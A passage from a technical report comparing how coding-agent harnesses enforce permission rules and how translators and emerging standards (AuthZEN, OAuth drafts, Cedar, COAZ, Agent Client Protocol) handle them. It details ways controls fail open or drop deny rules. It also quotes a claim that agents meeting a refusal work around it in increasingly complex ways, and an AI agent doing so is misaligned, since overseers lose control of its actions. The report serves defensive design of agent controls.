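Omnigent, the Databricks program that coordinates other harnesses, has a larger translation layer. Barbaste and colleagues found that it enforces one set of policies for administrators, agents and sessions through Claude Code's hooks, Cursor's hooks and other vendors' mechanisms. It is meant to fail closed, and its test suite checks that a policy can deny a call, but the developers had completed live verification for only four of its adapters. Omnigent wraps Claude Code in its own sandbox but relies on Codex's built-in sandbox for Codex.

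### When a rule has no equivalent

agentseam stops with an error when it can't translate a rule. This is the safest response to a missing ban, because nobody is left believing that VS Code refuses `curl`. The cost is that someone has to solve the problem another way, perhaps with a hook, before an automated check will pass. agentseam also still prints the settings it could translate. A script that ignores the error code would install the allow rule for `npm test` without the ban on `curl`.

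dotai makes some rules stricter instead. Cursor's command-line agent has no ask list, so dotai turns "ask" into "deny". For line 3, this means that the agent can't push at all, even with a colleague ready to approve it. The policy's restrictions survive, but the team loses work it meant to permit and may respond by deleting the rule. A Cursor hook could preserve the prompt, but dotai writes only permission settings.

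agentseam's hooks also become stricter when a harness can't do what a check requests. If a check wants to rewrite a command and the harness doesn't support rewriting, agentseam asks a person to approve the call. If the harness can't ask at that point either, agentseam blocks it.

Dropping a rule is the easiest response to implement, and its effect depends on the rule. Dropping an allow rule usually adds an extra prompt, but dropping a deny rule can let through a call that nothing else blocks. For example, agent-perms' sample policy allows the `Read` tool but denies `.env`. Crush accepts only a list of allowed tools, with no patterns or denials, so the translated policy presumably allows `Read` without the exception for `.env`.

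dotai skips every rule for Copilot and Antigravity and prints a warning. The person who runs the converter sees that warning, but colleagues who later download the generated files probably don't. dotai may also be dropping rules unnecessarily. agentseam writes allow rules for Copilot in VS Code, and Copes's guide to Antigravity describes permissions there.

A translator can log a warning and still return the most permissive result. *Codex CLI Adapter* documents agent-hooks-bridge, a library that runs one hook script in several harnesses. If the script returns "ask" for a Codex `PermissionRequest`, the library logs a warning and sends "allow". OpenAI says that "allow" skips the approval prompt here, while sending no decision leaves the normal prompt in place. Sending no decision would therefore be closer to "ask".

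For a ban, a translator should stop with an error if it can't find a stricter equivalent that the team accepts. Dropping a rule is reasonable mainly for allow rules.

### Translations that go out of date

A translation that is correct when its developer writes it can be wrong a few months later if the target harness changes its format, even if nobody edits the policy. This drift is a separate problem from a missing feature, because the harness may still be able to express the rule in the new format.

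Barbaste and colleagues measured how quickly harnesses change by comparing the source code of the same eight harnesses in April and July 2026. In April, user-configurable hooks were mostly a Claude Code feature. By July, nine of the eleven harnesses in the enlarged study had them. Three of the study's general observations from April also needed substantial revision. The researchers concluded that inventories of features "decay in weeks", while descriptions of basic structure had lasted. A translator's table of tool names and reply formats is an inventory of this kind.

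Several translators show signs of this:

- rskim 2.3.1, a tool that shortens what agents read and rewrites some commands, does nothing through hooks in Codex because its developers believed Codex had no equivalent of `PreToolUse`. It now has an event with that exact name.
- Empathic listed Clash's Codex adapter as ready by 30 March 2026, but Codex's hooks became stable only in April. The adapter may have been written for an earlier format.
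- agent-hooks-bridge writes Codex hooks to `.codex/hooks.toml`. OpenAI lists `hooks.json` and `config.toml` as the places where Codex looks. The library also drops rewritten commands for Codex, although Codex now accepts them.
- dotai and agent-perms both describe OpenCode's permissions as patterns nested under each tool. OpenCode version 2 uses a list of rules with an action, a resource and an effect, so their output depends on whether version 2 still accepts the older form.

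Changes outside a harness's permission files can also alter its behaviour. Barbaste and colleagues found that the instructions for Codex's newest models no longer included a rule against making commits, because OpenAI had moved such behaviour into feature settings. Mistral Vibe's developers deleted a similar "Never Commit" instruction. After an update like this, a team with an unchanged policy might see more requests for `git commit`. If line 2 allows them all, it will let through more commits than it did when the team wrote it.

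Most of the projects' tests can't detect changes in the harnesses. nlsmdn's script regenerates the permission files before each commit and blocks the commit if they differ from the files on disk. This catches a developer who edits one file by hand, but the check would still pass if OpenAI changed what `allow` means. agent-perms' developers ask contributors for tests that convert a policy to another format and back, which can confirm that the two halves of the converter are consistent with each other. One of Clash's tests checks that "allow" becomes `proceed` for Codex, so it would pass even if Codex no longer accepted `proceed`.

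agentseam deals with drift more directly, at least for hooks. It records when someone last verified each harness and flags any entry older than 90 days. In version 0.5.0, the entries for Codex, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot date from 28 August 2026, so without a new check they would have gone out of date on 26 November. Ninety days was also the interval in which Barbaste and colleagues had to revise three observations, so the limit seems generous.

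The most useful test would apply the original policy and each translation to the same tool calls, then compare the decisions and what the commands could reach. The documentation for dotai, agent-perms, agentseam and Clash reports no such test for permission rules, so their claims about fidelity mostly describe what the developers intended. The errors found here come from comparing documents and source code. A live test might show that some translations work better than the documents suggest, or that others fail in ways the documents don't reveal.

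## What a cross-vendor standard could and could not settle

Translators go out of date because each vendor changes its formats on its own. A common standard seems the obvious remedy, and several organisations spent 2026 writing standards for "agent authorization". The phrase covers at least five jobs. Suppose an agent working for Alice, a member of the team, requests `git push`. A complete standard for that call would have to settle:

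- identity: how the Git server learns which agent is calling and whom it acts for
- the decision request: how the harness asks the program that holds the policy whether the push may go ahead
- the policy language: how the team writes line 3
- the description of the call: whether the harness reports the text `git push`, a list of words, or an upload to a particular server
- enforcement: what the harness does with the answer, and what it does if no answer comes

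Nearly all the differences between harnesses belong to the last three jobs, but most of the current standards work is on the first two.

### Identity and delegation

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, maintains OAuth, the sign-in standard that MCP's authorization rules build on. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) describes meetings in September at which the OAuth group examined whether OAuth's old assumptions still hold when agents act with less human involvement. Flanagan warns that a proposal doesn't become a standard just because the group discusses it.

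*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), written by people at AWS, OpenAI and three other companies, explains how to apply existing standards to agents and defines no new protocol. According to the IETF, a working group has adopted the draft and continues it under the name AIMS.

Other proposals overlap. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) identifies two independent drafts called AAuth. One, by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, would extend OAuth. The other, *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026), defines a protocol for agents that access remote resources and treats agent governance as a separate layer. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used sign-in standard, is using Hardt's draft as an input to its own work.

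Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and many people have:

- Xue (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, combines several OAuth extensions, including one that records evidence of a user's consent.
- Kumar (2026) covers consent and delegation but explicitly leaves out policy languages and agent orchestration.
- Cruz (2026), in *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0*, proposed another profile in February, which expired in August.
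- Jia and Peng (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows*, would let an agent request all the scopes for a long task at once, so that the user consents less often.

Consent in that last draft happens at a sign-in service, so a harness would still show its own prompt before `git push`. If anything, the harness's rules would matter more, because the agent would hold every permission from the start of the task.

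In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. It published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), in February, and its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* describes the work as a "potential" project. NIST would adapt existing standards such as OAuth and study how to trace an agent's action back to the person who delegated it, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference session on next steps scheduled for 10 November.

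The summaries of these efforts describe work on agents' identities and their access to services, but none mentions local files, shell commands or a harness's prompts. The software company Cerbos makes a similar point about OAuth, which can establish that a token is valid but not whether a particular action should run. A Git server could use such a standard to refuse Alice's agent, but the standard would not specify whether the harness should open `.env`.

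### Asking for a decision

The OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN group has the most mature standard for the second job. The foundation approved the group's Authorization API 1.0 as final in January 2026, by 81 votes to 1 with 25 abstentions, according to its *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (2026). The API connects a policy decision point, which evaluates the policy, to a policy enforcement point, which carries out the decision. For a coding agent, the harness would be the enforcement point.

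According to Curity's *OpenID Authorization Exchange (AuthZEN)*, the group saw a need for this because an enforcement point built for Open Policy Agent, a widely used policy engine, can't use a XACML engine. Neither engine can process requests written for the other.

Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, require every request to have a subject, an action and a resource. A harness could ask about the push like this:

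```json
{
  "subject": { "type": "user", "id": "alice@example.com" },
  "action": { "name": "run_command" },
  "resource": { "type": "shell_command", "id": "git push" }
}
```

The specification fixes the fields but not their values. A second harness could send the action `Bash` and the resource type `tool`, and its request would be just as valid. A policy that matches `run_command` would then apply to the first harness but not the second. The specification's examples are about documents, accounts and library books, and it has no shared terms for local files or shell commands.

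A harness can also send several requests at once and choose how to combine the answers. For `git status && npm test`, it could send a request for each command and select `deny_on_first_deny`, which stops at the first refusal. This fits how most harnesses treat joined commands. Another option, `permit_on_first_permit`, stops at the first approval and would be dangerous here. With either option, the harness must first split the command correctly.

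The answer is either `true` or `false`, which leaves no direct way to say "ask". A decision point can attach extra information to its answer, so there are two ways to represent line 3:

| Answer for `git push` | Harness that understands the extra information | Harness that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| `true`, on condition that a person approves | asks | may run the push |
| `false`, with an offer to request approval | asks | refuses |

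For the first answer, Gazitt and colleagues say only that a harness "MAY" reject a decision if it doesn't understand the attached information, so one conforming harness could refuse the push while another runs it. The second answer is conservative, because a harness that ignores the offer still refuses the push.

McGuinness (2026), in *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile*, a draft from June, takes the second route. For line 3, it would work as follows:

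1. The harness asks about the push and receives `false`, with an offer that expires at a stated time.
2. The harness submits a request for approval and receives a handle, an identifier that it can use to check on the request.
3. An approval service accepts or rejects the request.
4. If the service accepts, the harness asks about the push again. It runs the push only if the new answer is `true`.

The handle stays valid if the harness restarts, so a job on a build server could wait hours for a colleague to approve the push, whereas Gemini CLI's headless mode would refuse it at once. The draft doesn't define how to pause and resume the job, so the harness would need its own way to do that.

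In its June announcement of the draft, the OpenID Foundation (2026) says that companies have until now had to express "not yet" through proprietary integrations. Nick Davis of the identity company Okta says in the same announcement that an agent that meets a refusal today "works around it in increasingly complex ways". An offer of approval gives the agent a better option, although nobody quoted in the announcement provides evidence that agents would choose it.

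McGuinness deliberately leaves out how approvers see and respond to requests. The approver can be "human or automated", so the same approval request for `git push` could go to a colleague at one company and a language model at another. Each company would have to configure its approval service to require a person.

The OpenID Foundation's *AuthZEN Working Group* lists another draft that would make the first answer in the table safer. The draft defines obligations much like XACML's and a way for the two programs to find out which obligations they both support.

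### Permission requests between agents and editors

The Agent Client Protocol, which connects coding agents to editors, is much closer to the routine work of a harness. It has messages for writing files, starting terminals and requesting permission. According to Agent Client Protocol's *Interface RequestPermissionRequest*, an agent sends the permission request when it needs the user's authorization for a potentially sensitive operation, and the editor shows the user the options and returns the answer. The four kinds of option are allow once, allow always, reject once and reject always.

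The protocol has shared terms for file writes, shell commands and permission prompts. It specifies the form of a prompt, but the agent decides which calls require one.

Implementations have differed even on the form of permission requests. In *ACP: add reject_always permission option*, a user on Cursor's forum reported that Cursor's command-line agent offered only three of the four options. GitHub user jflam reported that Copilot CLI sent no permission requests in ACP mode and approved calls internally. Both reports come from individual users, and the vendors may have since fixed the problems.

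The program that receives an agent's permission requests also affects the result. AgentOS, which the company Rivet makes for running agents, approves every request unless the developer chooses `ask`. An agent can therefore follow the protocol and request permission before every push without any person seeing the request.

### Policy languages

AuthZEN doesn't specify a policy language, so a company can choose one. For example, cidaas' *Policy Decision API* answers AuthZEN requests by evaluating rules in Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent. Cedar, discussed earlier for its ability to compare policies, is the other obvious candidate.

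Line 5 of the example policy is easy to write in Cedar:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"search",
        resource == Server::"issue_tracker");

forbid (principal, action,
        resource == Server::"issue_tracker")
unless { action == Action::"search" };
```

In Cedar, a `forbid` rule always overrides a `permit` rule, much as a deny rule does in Claude Code. The `unless` clause supplies the exception that Claude Code's permission rules can't express. Line 3 is harder to express because Cedar has no "ask" decision. A Rego rule can return any structured value, including the word "ask", but the harness still has to handle it.

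Either language would also settle some of the confusion about path patterns. In Cedar, a star matches any characters, including slashes. Rego's glob function lets the policy author list the separators that a star can't cross. But neither language determines which path the harness submits. If one harness sends `.env`, another sends the full path, and a third resolves a symbolic link and sends the target's path, the same pattern can still give different results.

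The same problem affects the names in the Cedar example. `Action::"search"` and `Server::"issue_tracker"` mean something only because someone wrote a schema and made the harness use it. The format used by agent-perms, the converter described earlier, is at least based on agents' tools, but it has far less support than Cedar or Rego.

Policy languages for agents are also still changing. *AWS Dogwood* (McDaniel, 2026) describes an AWS project that adds stateful authorization, in which a decision can depend on earlier events. For instance, a stateful policy might restrict uploads once an agent has read a secret, which a rule about one call at a time can't do. A standard that defined a policy as a function of the current call alone would leave out stateful authorization, even if it turned out to be valuable.

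### Describing a tool call

The AuthZEN group also has a project, COAZ, that maps operations in other protocols to AuthZEN requests. In July, *Getting Cozy with COAZ* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) announced two drafts, a general framework and a binding for MCP. The binding gives every MCP method a default mapping, and individual tools can declare their own.

An earlier draft of *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) gives the example of a tool that copies a file between two storage locations. The mapping turns one call into two questions: whether Alice may read the source and whether she may write to the destination. A rule against reading a file then also stops the agent from copying it, even if whoever wrote the rule doesn't know the copying tool exists.

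Participants disagreed about whether this was the right way to describe calls. In March, a participant in the mailing-list thread *Updated COAZ proposal* compared two ways to describe a call to a tool named `get_file`. A server could check whether the user may call `get_file` with a certain path, or whether the user may read the object at that path. The first description can have the same structure for every tool. The second depends on what the tool does, but the participant thought people would adopt it more naturally.

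For coding agents, the question is whether a rule about `.env` restricts one file-reading tool or every way of reading the file. The reply in *Updated COAZ proposal* pointed out that the draft used the tool's name as the action unless the mapping specified another. Babeanu (2026), in *Updated COAZ proposal*, wanted the group to agree on the mappings first and treat how tools advertise them as secondary. The default mappings in the July drafts are a step towards that agreement.

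For line 5, COAZ could work well. A gateway in front of the tracker would request authorization for `search` in the same terms whichever harness made the call. But a harness's own shell and file tools don't send MCP messages. Someone could write a binding for them under the general framework, though the OpenID Foundation lists only an MCP binding. Its members know that the gap matters. In a post on its site, board member Atul Tulshibagwale calls the developer's workstation the hardest place to secure an AI agent.

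### Enforcement

AuthZEN requires an enforcement point to refuse an operation when the answer is `false`. But Gazitt and colleagues acknowledge that the decision point has to trust the enforcement point, which both supplies the facts and carries out the decision. If the decision point returns an error instead of a decision, the harness still has to choose between failing open and failing closed.

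*Proposal: Make permission checks required for file writes and terminal execution*, from a user of the Agent Client Protocol, argues that the protocol's existing permission message is well designed but optional. It would require agents to request permission before they write a file or create a terminal, at least for credential and system files. Read strictly, the broader version would conflict with line 2 of the example policy, which lets `git` commands run without a prompt, unless an earlier "allow always" counted as permission.

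A body that could bring the vendors together already exists. In December 2025, the Linux Foundation formed the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), with founding contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block. It started with three projects: MCP, Block's agent goose, and AGENTS.md, a common file format for written guidance to coding agents. It announced 97 more members in early 2026. None of the three projects is a common format for permission rules.

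| Effort | Main job | Status | Local files, shell commands and prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS (IETF) | identity | working group draft | not in its summary |
| NIST's project | identity | concept paper, February 2026 | not in its summary |
| AuthZEN's API | decision request | final, January 2026 | can carry them, but has no shared terms |
| McGuinness's profile | decision request | draft, June 2026 | covers approval, but not how a prompt looks or who answers |
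| Agent Client Protocol | decision request | version 1, with version 2 in draft | has messages for file writes, terminals and prompts |
| Cedar and Rego | policy language | in use | no built-in terms |
| COAZ | description of a call | drafts, July 2026 | only MCP messages so far |
| Agentic AI Foundation | hosts shared projects | formed December 2025 | no permission format among its founding projects |

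### The argument for a common policy standard

Someone who wants the vendors to go further and share one policy standard has to believe that the vendors can agree on what decisions and combining rules mean, that they can describe tool calls in common terms, that outsiders can test enforcement, and that the vendors will conform to the standard.

**Decisions and combining rules.** This is the most plausible part of a cross-vendor standard. Claude Code, Codex and Zed already apply the strictest matching rule, and a policy can name its combining algorithm, as in XACML. The main difficulty is that the number of possible decisions varies. AuthZEN has two, most harnesses have three, and Claude Code's hooks have a fourth. According to McGuinness's blog post *Authorization Denied Is No Longer Enough*, a proposal called AARM has five: allow, deny, modify, step up to human approval, and defer until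 there is more context.

A standard could state a stricter substitute for each decision that a harness lacks. A harness without "defer" could ask, and one that can't ask could deny. agentseam's hooks already work roughly this way. The standard would also have to define what an allowed command may do. Otherwise, Codex could treat "allow" as permission to leave the sandbox, Claude Code could treat it as permission to skip a prompt, and both would conform.

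**Common descriptions of tool calls.** The COAZ drafts suggest that a common description is feasible for tools with structured inputs, such as those that read a file, fetch a page or search a tracker. Shell commands are the serious obstacle, because a shell tool's input is a program and the harness can't reliably list what the program will touch before it runs. Three of the five lines in the example policy are about shell commands.

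The standard could describe a shell command by its words alone and leave its effects to the sandbox. `["git", "push"]` would then mean the same thing in every harness, provided the standard also specified how to split chains, remove wrappers and treat scripts too complicated to split. A shared parser wouldn't be enough, because harnesses that already share one still differ on these points. The vendors could agree on such a procedure, but it would be long and would govern only the wording of commands.

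A tester can check enforcement by running a harness, requesting a push and seeing whether the server changes. Such tests work well for fixed rules but less well when a language model decides. For those decisions, a test could measure the model's reliability as a rate over many calls, as Anthropic and OpenAI do for their reviewing models. The standard would then need to state what rate is good enough.

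Frequent releases are a practical problem for certification. A harness that earned a certificate in spring might behave differently by the time a team installs it in autumn. If vendors were willing, they could run the tests on every release, as software companies commonly do with their own tests.

There are some encouraging signs that vendors may be willing to conform to a shared standard. OpenAI copied the names of Claude Code's hook events into Codex, and competitors have put projects into a common foundation. Large customers can also put pressure on vendors. The makers of the Claude and Codex harnesses have a reason to support shared controls, because VS Code normally disables both harnesses under an organisation's Copilot controls.

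The best argument for waiting is that vendors are still finding out what works. A standard written in early 2025 would probably have defined "ask" as a question to a person. People did much worse than auto mode in Anthropic's later experiment, so requiring every vendor to keep asking them could have left users less protected. Sandboxes also differ because vendors are still working out how much they can restrict without breaking ordinary development.

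This argument is persuasive about reviewers and sandboxes but much less so about details such as path patterns. In OpenCode `*` matches across slashes, while in Claude Code it doesn't, and nobody learns anything about safety from that difference. A standard could settle such details now and leave the choice of reviewer open, as long as the policy's author can find out who or what will answer permission requests.

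### Two precedents

XACML is the precedent for testing decisions. OASIS has published conformance tests that anyone with an XACML engine can run. Each test typically pairs a policy and a request with the expected response. However, the specification makes some features optional, such as attribute selectors, which look up values in a request's XML content. A policy that uses them is valid XACML but may not work in every conforming engine.

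These tests support the first part of the argument by showing that a standard can determine the decision for a given policy and request. But they don't cover how the request is described or how the decision is enforced. In XACML 3.0, a "deny-biased" enforcement point refuses unless the answer is a permit, while a "permit-biased" one goes ahead unless the answer is a deny. If the engine reports an error, the first refuses the operation and the second allows it, even though both use an engine that passes every test. Hooks that fail closed differ from hooks that fail open in almost the same way.

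A standard way to write policies doesn't guarantee that they will be enforced, as Kubernetes shows. A Kubernetes user can write a NetworkPolicy, a standard description of which programs may communicate over the network. Kubernetes stores the policy but relies on a separate network plugin to enforce it. Without a plugin that supports it, the policy has no effect, according to minikube's *Network Policy*. The plain installation of minikube, which runs a small Kubernetes system on one computer, has no such support. SCS's *KaaS Networking Standard* notes that the plugin Flannel doesn't enforce network policies by itself either, though users can combine it with another plugin that does.

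In such a case, the user has written a valid policy in the standard format and the system has accepted it, but all the traffic still gets through. This is worse than an error message because the user has reason to feel protected. Gemini CLI's workspace policies have the same weakness.

Plugins that do enforce the policies haven't always enforced them the same way. Kubernetes (2021) reports that by April 2020 many vendors were implementing plugins "in subtly different ways", and users were becoming confused. Some plugins supported only part of the standard, and others added features of their own. For example, some couldn't restrict traffic to a named port, and others didn't work with certain types of IP address.

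Contributors responded by forming a group for network policies, and they built a conformance validator named Cyclonus. It generates policies, tries connections between programs, and checks whether the connections that succeed are the ones the policy should permit. It therefore tests the effects of a policy, unlike the XACML tests. SCS, an open-source cloud project, publishes a list of plugins that comply with its networking standard, which gives vendors a commercial reason to support the policies.

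The comparison with harnesses is imperfect because network traffic is easier to describe than an agent's actions. A connection has an address and a port, which are the same for every plugin. Even so, exposing the differences between plugins took a common format, a group to maintain it and tests of real connections. Harness vendors would face a harder problem and would start without any of these.

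### Smaller agreements

The vendors don't have to choose between a full standard and nothing. Shared test cases would probably help soonest, because outsiders could write and run them without waiting for a vendor to agree. For the example policy, a few might look like this:

| Action | Expected decision | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| the model reads `.env` with a file tool | deny | the model hasn't received the contents |
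| the test suite opens `.env` | no separate decision | whether it succeeded |
| the model requests `git push` and nobody answers | ask | the server hasn't changed |
| the model requests `curl` for a test site | deny | the site has received nothing |
| the model calls the tracker's `close_issue` tool | deny | the issue is still open |

The second row has no single correct result, because line 1 doesn't specify whether the team's tests may use the passwords. The team would have to decide this to write the tests. To compare harnesses, it would be enough to publish what happened in each one and let readers judge.

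Codex's built-in rule tests and its `execpolicy check` command already do part of this job without running an agent. Other harnesses would need something similar, or a tester would have to run the whole program and make sure it received the intended call, since a real model might choose a different one. The work would grow quickly as operating systems, modes and versions were added. The tests would also cover only a sample of calls and prove nothing about the rest.

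Publishing capability statements would take less work. A vendor could state, in machine-readable form, whether its hooks fail open, whether a model can answer the prompt from an ask rule, and whether file tools follow the sandbox's limits. A translator could then refuse to produce a policy that the harness can't enforce, without relying on its developer's reading of documentation that may be out of date.

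Parts of this already exist in other protocols. Under the Agent Client Protocol, a client and an agent exchange their capabilities when they first connect. AuthZEN lets a decision point publish and sign a list of its capabilities. But that list describes the program that makes decisions, while a translator needs to know about the program that enforces them. Gazitt and colleagues mention the enforcement point's capabilities only as an example of information that a request might include.

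A capability statement can also be wrong if the vendor misunderstands its own product. A signature proves who made a claim but not that the claim is true. A statement based on OpenAI's documentation would have repeated the error about file reads that Duke's guide reported. The statements would be more useful with test results attached, which is how agentseam limits its own grades.

A small common core with declared extensions would require more agreement than either of these. The core could cover the three decisions, one combining rule, file reads and edits by the harness's own tools, and MCP tools under a fixed naming scheme. Vendors could add the rest as extensions. If its combining rule allowed exceptions, the core would express line 5 and part of line 1. The three lines about shell commands would depend on extensions until the vendors agreed on how to read commands.

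Other standards have grown in this way. Logius' *NLgov Profile for OpenID AuthZEN Authorization API 1.0.0* adapts the AuthZEN API for the Dutch government. Later documents can add to version 1.0 of the API but not change it. The draft version 2 of the Agent Client Protocol accepts unfamiliar values if their names begin with an underscore, so a new feature doesn't break an older program.

Permission rules need more caution than editor display options, because a harness that ignores an unfamiliar deny rule gives the agent access, while an older editor that ignores an unfamiliar display option only deprives the user of a convenience. AuthZEN tells receivers to ignore unknown fields, which suits optional information but not bans. XACML's rule for obligations is safer, because an enforcement point must refuse access if it can't interpret one. A common core for harnesses would need a similar rule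 for every extension that restricts the agent, even though users would then see a harness refuse work because a colleague's policy uses a feature it doesn't have.
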